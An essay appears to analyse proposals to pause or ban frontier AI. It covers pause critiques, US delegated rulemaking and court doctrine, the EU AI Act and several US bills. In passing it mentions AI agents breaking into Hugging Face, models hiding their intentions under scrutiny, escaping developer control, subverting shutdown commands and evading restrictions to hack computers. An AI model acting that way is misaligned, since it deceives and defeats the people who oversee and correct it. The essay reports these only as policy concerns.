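Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argues that even a well-meant pause would increase the danger. She expects a realistic pause to cover a few Western countries and leave out hardware. The price-performance of AI chips had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, systems would get 16 times faster over a ten-year pause and 256 times faster over twenty years. Companies could then exploit a very large compute overhang if governments lifted the pause all at once. Lifting it gradually would help, but Belrose doubts that politicians would manage a careful schedule.

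David Manheim agreed that stopping and then removing every limit would be dangerous, but called the essay a straw man because nobody was proposing that. He wanted governments to start by monitoring computing power and enforcing existing laws, with limits on dangerous models as a step toward an international agreement. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee an agreement, and asked whether the pause would be worse than nothing if none followed.

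They disagree mainly because Manheim judges the policy that campaigners describe, while she judges the one that governments would probably pass. She is right that campaigners should answer for the likely result. But opponents of a pause should meet the same standard, and since 2023 the likely result of not pausing has included promises that companies can withdraw and a White House accord that no court can enforce.

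There is little historical evidence on the build-up of unused computing power. One analysis found no clear example of the same effect in other technologies, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development*. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may be unusual, because computing power might be its bottleneck and will get cheaper during a pause anyway. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that companies had kept building data centres while their training runs grew more slowly than before, which left more spare capacity for a sudden increase. So some unused capacity can build up without a pause, though a long halt would surely add to it.

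Her other main argument is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, and she thinks they achieved little. She considered GPT-4 already well behaved, so she expected researchers to learn little more if they were stuck with it. This is less of a problem for a pause that starts now, since researchers could spend years studying the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But the break-in also supports her argument, because nobody could have observed it by studying GPT-4.

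### A temporary halt that becomes permanent

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10% to 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. Governments could pass an open-ended halt on purpose, keep extending a short one, or regulate so strictly that nobody builds advanced AI.

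Barnett's example of an extended halt is Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later closed all of it. The example is weaker than it looks, because Germany had already legislated to leave nuclear power in 2002 and had extended its reactors' operating lives only months before the accident. Barnett also cites the 1958 halt to nuclear testing, which he says governments later wrote into a treaty. The treaty came in 1963, but the halt had collapsed in 1961.

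He contrasts these with moratoria that ended, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the American one on dangerous virus experiments. In both cases, new rules replaced the moratorium. Biologists agreed on safety precautions at a conference in 1975, and the US government resumed funding in 2017 under a new review process. A campaign worried about a permanent halt could ask for the replacement rules along with the pause.

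AI may lack an equivalent. Barnett expected that if companies had to prove their systems safe, they might fail for decades, because a model could hide its intentions even under close examination. Enforcing the halt would also take more and more force. He suggested that 10²⁴ FLOP of computation, which cost about $1 million in 2023 and gets cheaper every few years, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. Governments might end up policing ordinary research, perhaps through a world government.

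Supporters of a long pause can reply that if nobody can tell after thirty years whether an AI system is safe, the pause is working as they intended. It becomes a mistake only if the danger was exaggerated or if officials ignore good evidence of safety. Barnett did think the danger was exaggerated, and in 2023 he could fairly say that the behaviour of real systems gave the arguments little support. The incidents of 2026 make that harder to defend, although a break-in is far less serious than a catastrophe. He also expected every relevant country to regulate AI and monitor its training without extra campaigning, but the US government has done much less.

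The third premise concerns how hard a rule is to correct, which depends heavily on who passes it and how. Kansas voters imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic. Other November measures last 180 days. Biden's threshold disappeared in a day, which suggests that a rule can also be too easy to undo. A legislature can set an expiry date or let an agency update the numbers.

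### Narrow rules go wrong too

The specialists who wrote most of the existing AI rules made some of the same mistakes. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major regulation, in force or in draft, relied on the belief that ever larger pre-training runs were the main source of new abilities.

California and New York both chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but supplemented it differently. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while New York's original bill also covered smaller models derived from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). California's count excludes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Outsiders may also struggle to tell which models the law covers. Epoch AI guesses that Anthropic used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Claude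 Opus 4, so the threshold falls in the middle of the estimated range.

A legislator therefore has to choose between a rule so broad that the hospital can't finish its software for patients' notes and one so narrow that a dangerous model gets through. On this view the broad rule is the safer mistake, because the hospital can start again once Parliament amends the law, whereas Parliament may no longer exist to fix the law after an irreversible catastrophe.

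A small calculation shows when that is true. The unit is the cost of halting frontier AI for one year, including delayed medicines and lost growth. A five-year halt costs 5 units, a narrow law costs 0.1 over the same period, and a catastrophe costs 1,000. These values are invented, but the two starting risks come from people in the debate. Karnofsky's range for a world run by misaligned AI starts at 10%, and Belrose's range for an existential catastrophe from misalignment starts at 1%. Each policy's expected cost is its own cost plus 1,000 times the chance of catastrophe under that policy.

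| Risk under the narrow law | Risk under the halt | Expected cost of the narrow law | Expected cost of the halt | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 100.1 | 95 | Halt |
| 10% | 11% | 100.1 | 115 | Narrow law |
| 1% | 0.9% | 10.1 | 14 | Narrow law |
| 1% | 0.5% | 10.1 | 10 | Halt, barely |

The halt is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.49 percentage points. That is about a twentieth of the risk for someone who estimates it at 10% without a halt, and about half for someone who estimates it at 1%.

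A larger loss from the catastrophe strengthens the case for a halt only if the halt lowers the risk. If the loss is 10,000 units, the halt's advantage in the first row grows from about 5 units to 95, but its disadvantage in the second grows from about 15 to 105. A loss that large can justify a halt that lowers the risk only slightly, as in the third row. Belrose and Manheim disagree about whether a halt would lower the risk at all.

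The calculation also has to include any new dangers the halt creates. If enforcing it added a 1% chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, the halt's total in the first row would rise to 105, making the narrow law the better policy. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if a global pause worked. Manheim had already pointed out that the world has mostly contained nuclear weapons without ending up under a dictatorship, which is a good reason to think her figure is much too high. But in the first row, even a 0.6% chance of tyranny would make the halt the worse policy.

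The length of the halt also matters. With the same one-point reduction in risk, the halt in the first row stops being worthwhile after about ten years, though a longer halt might reduce the risk further. A campaigner defending a broad rule on these grounds would therefore do better to explain how the halt would cover post-training and how it would end, since describing extinction more vividly adds little to the case.

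## Leaving the technical details to regulators

Many campaigners would reply that someone else should deal with post-training. Holly Elmore and PauseAI UK, for example, would rather win agreement on the goal and leave the drafting to others. On this view, a legislature enacts the goal in general terms, and a regulator's engineers and lawyers work out the thresholds, tests and deadlines. Governments already rely on this approach, called delegated rulemaking, for medicines, aircraft and banks.

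For it to work, five things have to be true:

- the statute gives the regulator enough legal authority
- the regulator employs people who know the subject
- the courts uphold the rules it writes
- the companies it regulates don't dominate the process
- it finishes before the technology has moved on

### How a goal becomes a number

American clean-air law is the best example in the campaigners' favour. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and probably few of them had a view on the exact limit for any pollutant. By the end of that year Congress had passed a Clean Air Act requiring the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common pollutants. Congress left the figures to the agency, but they had to be "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety".

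The EPA can set limits on fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs, without a vote in Congress. It set an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1997, then cut it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024 as researchers found harm at lower concentrations.

Once a statute is in force, agency staff review the evidence and draft a proposed rule. The White House budget office checks the important drafts before the agency publishes them. Anyone can then send written comments, usually for a month or two. The agency must answer the significant comments and explain its choices when it publishes the final rule. Opponents can challenge that rule in federal court, where judges decide whether the agency had the power to make it, followed the right procedure and gave adequate reasons.

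Trucking companies and others sued over the EPA's 1997 limit, arguing partly that Congress had given the agency too little guidance. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in 2001 and held that the agency could not consider the cost of compliance. A lower court dismissed the remaining objections in 2002. The areas that broke the limit did not have to start planning how to comply until the EPA listed them in December 2004, more than seven years after it had published the rule.

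Seven years would be far too slow for AI. Congress could save time by putting a temporary limit in the statute, to apply until the regulator replaced it. It could also borrow from the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to review its limits every five years and lets anyone sue if the agency misses a deadline. The American Lung Association sued in the 1990s, and a court ordered the EPA to finish the review that produced the 1997 limit.

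The comparison with air pollution is weaker on scientific evidence. The EPA could compare death rates in cities with cleaner and dirtier air, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes at different levels of training compute. An AI regulator told to protect the public with an adequate margin of safety would have to set a limit with much less evidence, which would make the limit easier for a company to attack in court.

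Experts also don't make the final decision, because a political appointee runs the EPA. In November 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency asked a court to strike down its own limit of 9 micrograms. If a campaign leaves the details to an agency, future presidents will also have a say in them through the people they appoint to run it.

### What American courts would ask

Three recent Supreme Court cases affect how much Congress can leave to regulators. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned another part of the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA bases limits for existing power stations on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency had decided that the best system included moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. It projected that coal's share of American electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. The Court held by six votes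 to three that an agency claiming such sweeping economic power needs "clear congressional authorization", and that the words "best system of emission reduction" didn't provide it. Lawyers call this requirement the major questions doctrine.

Suppose Congress told an agency to "reduce catastrophic risks from AI", and the agency ordered every company to stop training models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The companies would argue that Congress had never clearly authorised the agency to halt a large part of a major industry, and they would have a good chance of winning. A court might even suspend the order before ruling on it, as the Supreme Court did in 2016 with the EPA's power-station rule, which never took effect.

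Until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress banned the training of "dangerously capable" models and said nothing more, a judge who had never seen a capability test could end up deciding what the phrase covers.

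But the Court recognised that Congress may authorise an agency to define a term, or may use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A drafter can therefore protect the regulator by adding "The agency shall define 'dangerously capable' by rule." Judges would still check that the definition stayed within the statute and that the agency had good reasons for it, but they couldn't simply replace it with their own.

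The third case concerned how little guidance Congress can give an agency. The Constitution doesn't let Congress hand over its power to legislate, so a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that Congress must make clear "the general policy" and the boundaries of the agency's authority. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount of money from telecoms companies to subsidise services. According to SCOTUSblog, that was enough guidance. The Court also voted 6–3 to reject the complaint that the FCC had given away its power to a private company that helps run the scheme (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025)). This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI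 regulator to use outside testers or auditors, provided the regulator keeps the final decision.

The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much power, both in 1935, as the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes. But *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down another. The risk of being struck down is probably greatest for criminal laws, because in 1991 the Court left open whether Congress must give more guidance when an agency's rule defines a crime. That could matter for Bernie Sanders's bill, which includes long prison sentences.

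Congress can therefore let an agency set the threshold, but it has to state the agency's power explicitly. A statute that told an agency to pause the training of frontier models, and to define "frontier" by rule, would clearly authorise a halt, while one about "responsible AI development" would not. Campaigners who tone down a simple demand for a pause to reassure legislators could leave the regulator with a weaker case in court.

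Other countries have no major questions doctrine, but a British minister's regulations still can't go beyond the powers granted by the Act they are made under. The Commons committee's proposal would easily meet this requirement because it gives the regulator an explicit power to pause training.

### When legislators let go of the details

Legislators must also be willing to delegate. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argued that members of Congress weigh the time and expertise needed to write detailed policy, which they could use for other things, against the risk of trusting officials who may want something different.

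They tested this on 257 major American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they worked out the share of provisions that gave an agency some authority, then reduced it according to how many kinds of restriction Congress had attached, such as reporting duties, time limits and required hearings:

discretion = share of provisions that delegate × (1 − share of the possible restrictions used)

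A law that delegates in 40 of its 100 provisions and uses half of the possible restrictions would therefore score 0.2. Congress gave agencies less discretion when the president belonged to the other party, and more in complicated fields where committees struggled to gather the information they needed.

John Huber and Charles Shipan made a similar comparison in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), but measured officials' freedom by the length of statutes, reasoning that a longer law on the same subject usually leaves them less. American states wrote longer laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, when the legislature and governor were in conflict and the legislators had the time and staff to write them. Across 19 parliamentary democracies, coalition and minority governments tended to produce more detailed labour laws than single-party majorities did. Word counts are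 a crude measure, since a long statute can consist mostly of new powers for an agency, but the results were much the same as those of the earlier comparison, which used a quite different method.

Legislators tend to delegate complicated subjects like AI, but they do it most readily when they trust whoever will run the agency. Both American parties now have reasons to worry about how the other would use control over AI companies. State legislatures have already split on whether to delegate. New York let a new office write further rules under its AI law, while California removed the attorney general's power to update which developers its law covers. A campaign can't assume that legislators will give an agency a broad mandate, even if they all agree with the goal.

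### Who is still there after the vote

After a statute passes, campaigners stop protesting and companies' lawyers start writing to the regulators. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and which way the final rule had moved from the draft. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, but other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

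Part of the imbalance is in who files comments. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CRE's Proposed Interactive Public Dockets* cites a 2006 study of 40 rules from the same years, in which businesses filed 57% of the comments. People and groups outside both business and government filed 22%, and public interest groups filed 6% of that 22%, or about one comment for every 43 from businesses.

Much of the lobbying happens before regulators publish a draft for comment. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines the EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants for over 100 industries.

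| Stage of the EPA's air-toxics rules | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts with the EPA per rule, before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Share of public comments | 81% | 4% |
| Changes between the proposal and the final rule | Four in industry's favour for each one in the public's | |

Campaigners can't rely on judges to correct the imbalance, because courts rule on few regulations. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts had ruled on 8% of 90 air-toxics rules. These rules come from the same statute that supplies the campaigners' best example. The EPA later revised roughly 70% of them, making an average of more than four revisions to each rule it revised.

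The pattern appears elsewhere in the process. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through the White House budget office. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. *Comments That Count* (2026) looked at corporate governance rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. The commission was more likely to cite letters from listed companies in its final rules, and those letters materially changed the rules in the direction the companies wanted.

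None of this proves that lobbying caused the changes. An agency may propose a strict rule because it expects to weaken it later, and companies often know things the agency doesn't, such as what a filter costs or how a training run works. Industry also filed about 20 times as many air-toxics comments as public interest groups did but won only four times as many changes, so an extra comment can't have much effect. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment asked for clearer language, but much less often when it asked for a different policy.

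Campaigners could try to balance the lawyers' letters with hundreds of thousands of their own, but Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* found little evidence that mass comment campaigns made a coalition of organisations more successful. He and his assistants compared draft and final rules with what each organisation had asked for, and scored its success from −2, if the rule moved the opposite way, to 2, if it got most of its requests. He then grouped the organisations into coalitions and analysed 228 of them.

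Two of his cases show why. Before a 2015 rule on protected waters, a coalition of 15 environmental groups collected 943,931 comments supporting the draft and scored 1. In a dispute over measuring fine particles, three environmental groups faced 129 opponents without a mass campaign and also scored 1. The EPA ended the old policy as the three groups wanted but let states delay, a fairly good result for them. With frontier AI, though, a concession on timing could undo most of what the campaign had won.

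Judge-Lord points out that officials may anticipate a public campaign when they write a draft rule, an effect his method would miss. He also found that coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, though those members tended to side with business. So a public campaign might help by giving legislators a reason to watch the agency, even if officials ignore the public's letters.

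He quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who warned that an agency created by an attack on an industry will face that industry "alone and unprotected" if the movement behind the agency loses interest. An AI campaign that wants to leave the details to experts therefore needs money to keep a few experts of its own reading drafts for years after the march. PauseAI UK's evidence on the cyber-security bill was a small start.

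The regulator's staff matter just as much, since they have to judge what the companies tell them. In about 2010, the American workplace safety agency had 68 people to write all its rules, according to an article from the Center for Progressive Reform. The article also describes how companies can send a small staff so many letters, calls and petitions that it struggles to form its own view. Frontier AI companies can do this easily, and they can also hire the regulator's best people.

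### The European Union's test of the idea

The EU has already tried much of this with frontier AI. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, published a draft AI Act in April 2021 that had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added them and reached agreement in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

A developer whose model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act must tell the Commission, and may argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer has to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

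The Act lets the Commission change the number through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This is roughly what Elmore argues for. Legislators set a temporary figure and required officials to update it as training methods and hardware improve.

The Commission has been slow to use the power. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and national governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to pass a threshold chosen in 2023. Even with the power to change the threshold, officials still have to decide whether to raise it, to spare ordinary products, or lower it, to catch models trained more efficiently.

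The Commission turned to thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to work out the details of the duties. They led the drafting of a Code of Practice, with comments from nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. They missed a May deadline and published the final text on 10 July 2025. The process took a little over nine months, which is very quick by the EPA's standards.

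The experts added many details that a slogan or a statute could not include. Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cyber-security breach, including the theft of a model's parameters. They also promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable, an if-then commitment that covers training as well as release.

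But each company writes its own test of what is acceptable, subject to the Commission's scrutiny. The first draft also listed automated AI research and large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but neither has its own entry in the final list. The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act but can choose another way to show that it does.

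In July 2025 the Commission also published guidelines that solve one of the problems with PauseAI's thresholds, through a sensible exemption that no campaigner had asked for. Someone who adapts another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The hospital's model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the hospital could use up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its patients' notes without taking on those duties, which is far more than it needs. The imaginary company would have to notify the Commission of its new run, and could then carry on training.

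They did much worse on the Act's other main set of rules. These cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and rely on technical standards that European standards bodies write with a lot of help from industry. A company that follows the standards can presume it is obeying the law. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but they were not ready in time.

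On 8 July 2026, the EU postponed these duties, 25 days before many of them were due to apply. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI in products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules were in the original 2021 proposal, so they will take effect more than six years after they were proposed.

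The delay doesn't affect the rules on frontier models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. But the Omnibus weakened the Code's legal position. It removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by a formal act, a power that might have let it apply the code's terms to companies that refused to sign. Legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" anyway. Two years after the Act entered into force, they also urged the Commission to give its AI Office, which supervises frontier models, enough permanent staff with technical expertise, apparently because they still weren't sure it would.

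The same law added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. Legislators defined this ban in detail themselves, down to which body parts count. A company breaks it by selling a system intended for such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the standard can change with the technology. The ban shows that a legislature can combine a simple prohibition with a flexible technical standard, but it dealt with a harm that, unlike superintelligence, already existed and that everyone could recognise.

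### Testing first and legislating later

Two American senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, have proposed the opposite order, in which officials would study the most powerful models first and Congress would choose the permanent rules afterwards. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight, covering standards, licensing and hardware monitoring, which it would then update every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

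Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed, including training data and the model's parameters. Anyone who released a model without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, whereas California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The bill handles the risk of court challenges well. Congress itself would write the prohibition on release, so nobody could claim that an agency had invented it. Congress would also see test results before choosing a permanent rule, which should make that rule easier to defend. The Department of Energy is a sensible choice for the work. Its laboratories have supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, so it wouldn't have to start from nothing, as Sanders's proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would.

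But S. 2938 provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out, and good AI testers are expensive. The same review notes that the bill gives the department no direct power to regulate, but predicts that the scheme will turn into active regulation anyway. As written, the bill requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. If the testers found that a model could escape its developer's control, they would write a report and recommend ways to contain it, but the developer could still release the model.

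Some of the definitions need work too. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when somebody asked for three. Such a broad definition does little harm while testers only use it to decide what to look for. If Congress later copied it into a licensing law, companies could hardly release anything.

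The compute threshold in S. 2938 would also be hard to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models the programme covers, but it would take effect only after both houses of Congress passed a resolution approving it and the resolution became law. A busy Congress could therefore leave an obsolete threshold in place for the full seven years. In the EU, by contrast, a new threshold stands unless legislators object. The bill's threshold is the same as California's, so the imaginary company's new run would escape testing.

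The bill went to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley introduced it. By June 2026 it had two co-sponsors and had gone no further, according to LegisLetter's *DOE gets sweeping AI testing power*. Even if the bill passed, a campaign that wanted dangerous models kept off the market would have to win a second vote in Congress. By then, the companies would have spent at least a year learning what the testers were likely to recommend.

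## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 as a test case

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act reverses the order that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed: it would stop frontier development first, and a new regulator would write the permanent rules during the halt. Its sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The title could serve as a campaign slogan, but the bill also contains thresholds, definitions and prison sentences, which shows how much detail a simple demand can require when written into law.

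Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 without releasing the text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, not on 3 September as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reported. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, on 24 September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

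### A narrower definition

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defines superintelligence more broadly than their press release of 23 September does. The press release appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| Part of the definition | Summary, 3 September | Press release, 23 September |
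|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones | An AI that "exceeds" them |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Nearly finished systems | Covered if someone can "easily" modify them to qualify | Not mentioned |
| Danger to humanity | Able to disempower it | Able to destroy or disempower it |
| Danger to the US government | "Overthrowing or undermining" it | "Overthrowing" it |

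The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" leaves out AI that is as good as people but no better. Suppose a system tested in 20 fields equals human performance in 12, beats it in 5 and falls short in 3. Under the first definition, it matches or exceeds people in 17 fields, which is surely a broad range. Under the second, it would have to beat them in at least 11, so this part of the ban would not stop a company from building it. Many people would call that system AGI, and some protesters in London carried placards saying nobody should build AGI.

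The sponsors had a good reason to narrow the definition. Chatbots already on sale match people at many tasks, so a prosecutor could have tried to apply the first version to them. But neither version specifies which people to compare the AI with. A system that outperforms the average adult in most fields might still do worse than a specialist in each of them. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence avoided this problem by referring to "all humans".

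The part about easy modification also appears in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, as published by U.S. Congress. Without it, a developer could stop just short of superintelligence and get there later with a few weeks of reinforcement learning. The press release may have omitted this part only to save space. The release also left out the requirement that a system be able to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment, which the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported the same day.

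The bill's ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and Landes notes that lifting it would take another vote in Congress. That makes the bill stricter than the Statement, which more than 50,000 people signed and which would end the prohibition once there was scientific consensus and public support. Even one of the bill's supporters seems to want something milder. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times.

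### Who and what would have to pause

The pause is a separate measure that generally covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ "integer or floating-point operations", according to The Standard's account of the House bill. Because the threshold counts both kinds of arithmetic, as Biden's 2023 order did, a developer can't get under it by switching to integer calculations.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The ban on changes clears up an ambiguity in the 2023 demand, which left it unclear whether OpenAI could keep improving GPT-4. But it would also forbid security fixes to released models, unless the bill exempts them. The new regulator, which would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, wouldn't be running yet.

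The threshold is low enough to cover many existing models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. One of them is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and which anyone has been able to download since 2024. A university that fine-tuned its own copy would break the law, though inspectors would probably never detect it.

The secretary in charge of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, which is much quicker than waiting for Congress. But lowering it to keep up with better training methods could restrict older models that have not become any more dangerous. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every nine months, the rate estimated for computer vision, the secretary would have to cut the threshold to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year. The hospital's older model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the first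 adjustment would cover it. An exemption for small adaptations, like the one in the European Commission's guidelines, would solve this. If the final law allowed adjustments of any size in either direction, a secretary who disliked the pause could also raise the threshold until it covered almost nothing.

### When the pause would end

The Standard reports that the pause would last until the new department was "fully staffed" and had established the required safety rules. In their own summary, Sanders and Casar wanted the regulator to be "up and running", which is easier to achieve than "fully staffed" because large government departments nearly always have vacancies. If the law uses "fully staffed", it should specify which posts have to be filled.

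This is close to the regulatory pause that David Manheim defended in 2023, and it has the same clear end point. But the pause could end before anyone had learned to make AI safer, and the outcome would depend on the quality of the rules.

It would also depend on politics. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects borrowers and bank customers, in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, because Republican senators first wanted to change how it was run. An AI department could face similar delays, and senators who wanted the pause to continue would have a new reason to block appointments. A president who wanted it to end could fill the posts quickly and have the secretary issue weak rules.

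Enforcement would be weakest during the pause. The department is supposed to monitor frontier systems at every stage, but the pause ends at about the time the department becomes able to monitor them. Until then, ordinary federal prosecutors would probably have to rely on whistleblowers and company records.

### The ban on precursors

The bill would prohibit some systems that are not superintelligent, although its title mentions only superintelligence and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the sponsors as drawing a line on "one type of AI". As Del Schlangen explained in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment includes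 use inside the company.

The first listed characteristic is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors have also talked about models that subvert shutdown commands or can develop biochemical weapons. Casar said on a press call that the bill prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

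The precursor ban largely undoes the narrowing of the main definition. A system that equals people in most fields isn't superintelligent under the later wording. But if one of those fields is computer science, the system can probably do the work of an AI researcher, and companies could run thousands of copies of it. That would surely accelerate AI research greatly, so the precursor ban would prohibit the system anyway.

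The ban on possession could put a developer in violation before it knows what its model can do, because developers often discover a model's abilities only by testing it. The clause needs a short period in which a developer can report a dangerous ability and either remove it or delete the model. Without one, developers would have a reason not to test thoroughly.

### Permission and penalties

Once the pause ended, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute a qualifying model and separate approval to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The bill would therefore set up a permanent licensing system, which many policy specialists would count as a targeted rule, despite the word "ban" in the bill's title.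 The Trump administration also opposes the licensing system. Its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, as The Standard reports, although an Act of Congress would override it.

The Act's penalties are far heavier than those in any of the state laws. The sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forcing a company to dissolve and cancelling its charter. Companies could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. A company might accept California's $1 million fine as a cost of training, but it could not accept being closed on the same basis. However, a government might hesitate to close a company that employs thousands of people and supplies software to government departments, so the lesser penalties would probably matter more in practice.

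People who recklessly violate certain provisions of the Act could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that this applies to some company decision-makers and to individuals acting outside a company. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. In American criminal law, acting recklessly usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead without a good reason. An engineer who was surprised by a model's abilities would probably not count as reckless, but an executive who ignored the engineer's warning about them might.

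### The four projects

The table shows how the pause and the later approvals would affect the imaginary company and the hospital.

| Project | During the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| New run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Stops | Needs authorisation |
| Two months of reinforcement learning | Stops, because it modifies a covered model | Probably needs authorisation |
| Release of the finished model | Stops if training took at least 10²⁵ FLOP | Needs approval if it is still above the threshold |
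| Hospital's fine-tuning | Continues | Continues, unless a lower threshold covers its model |

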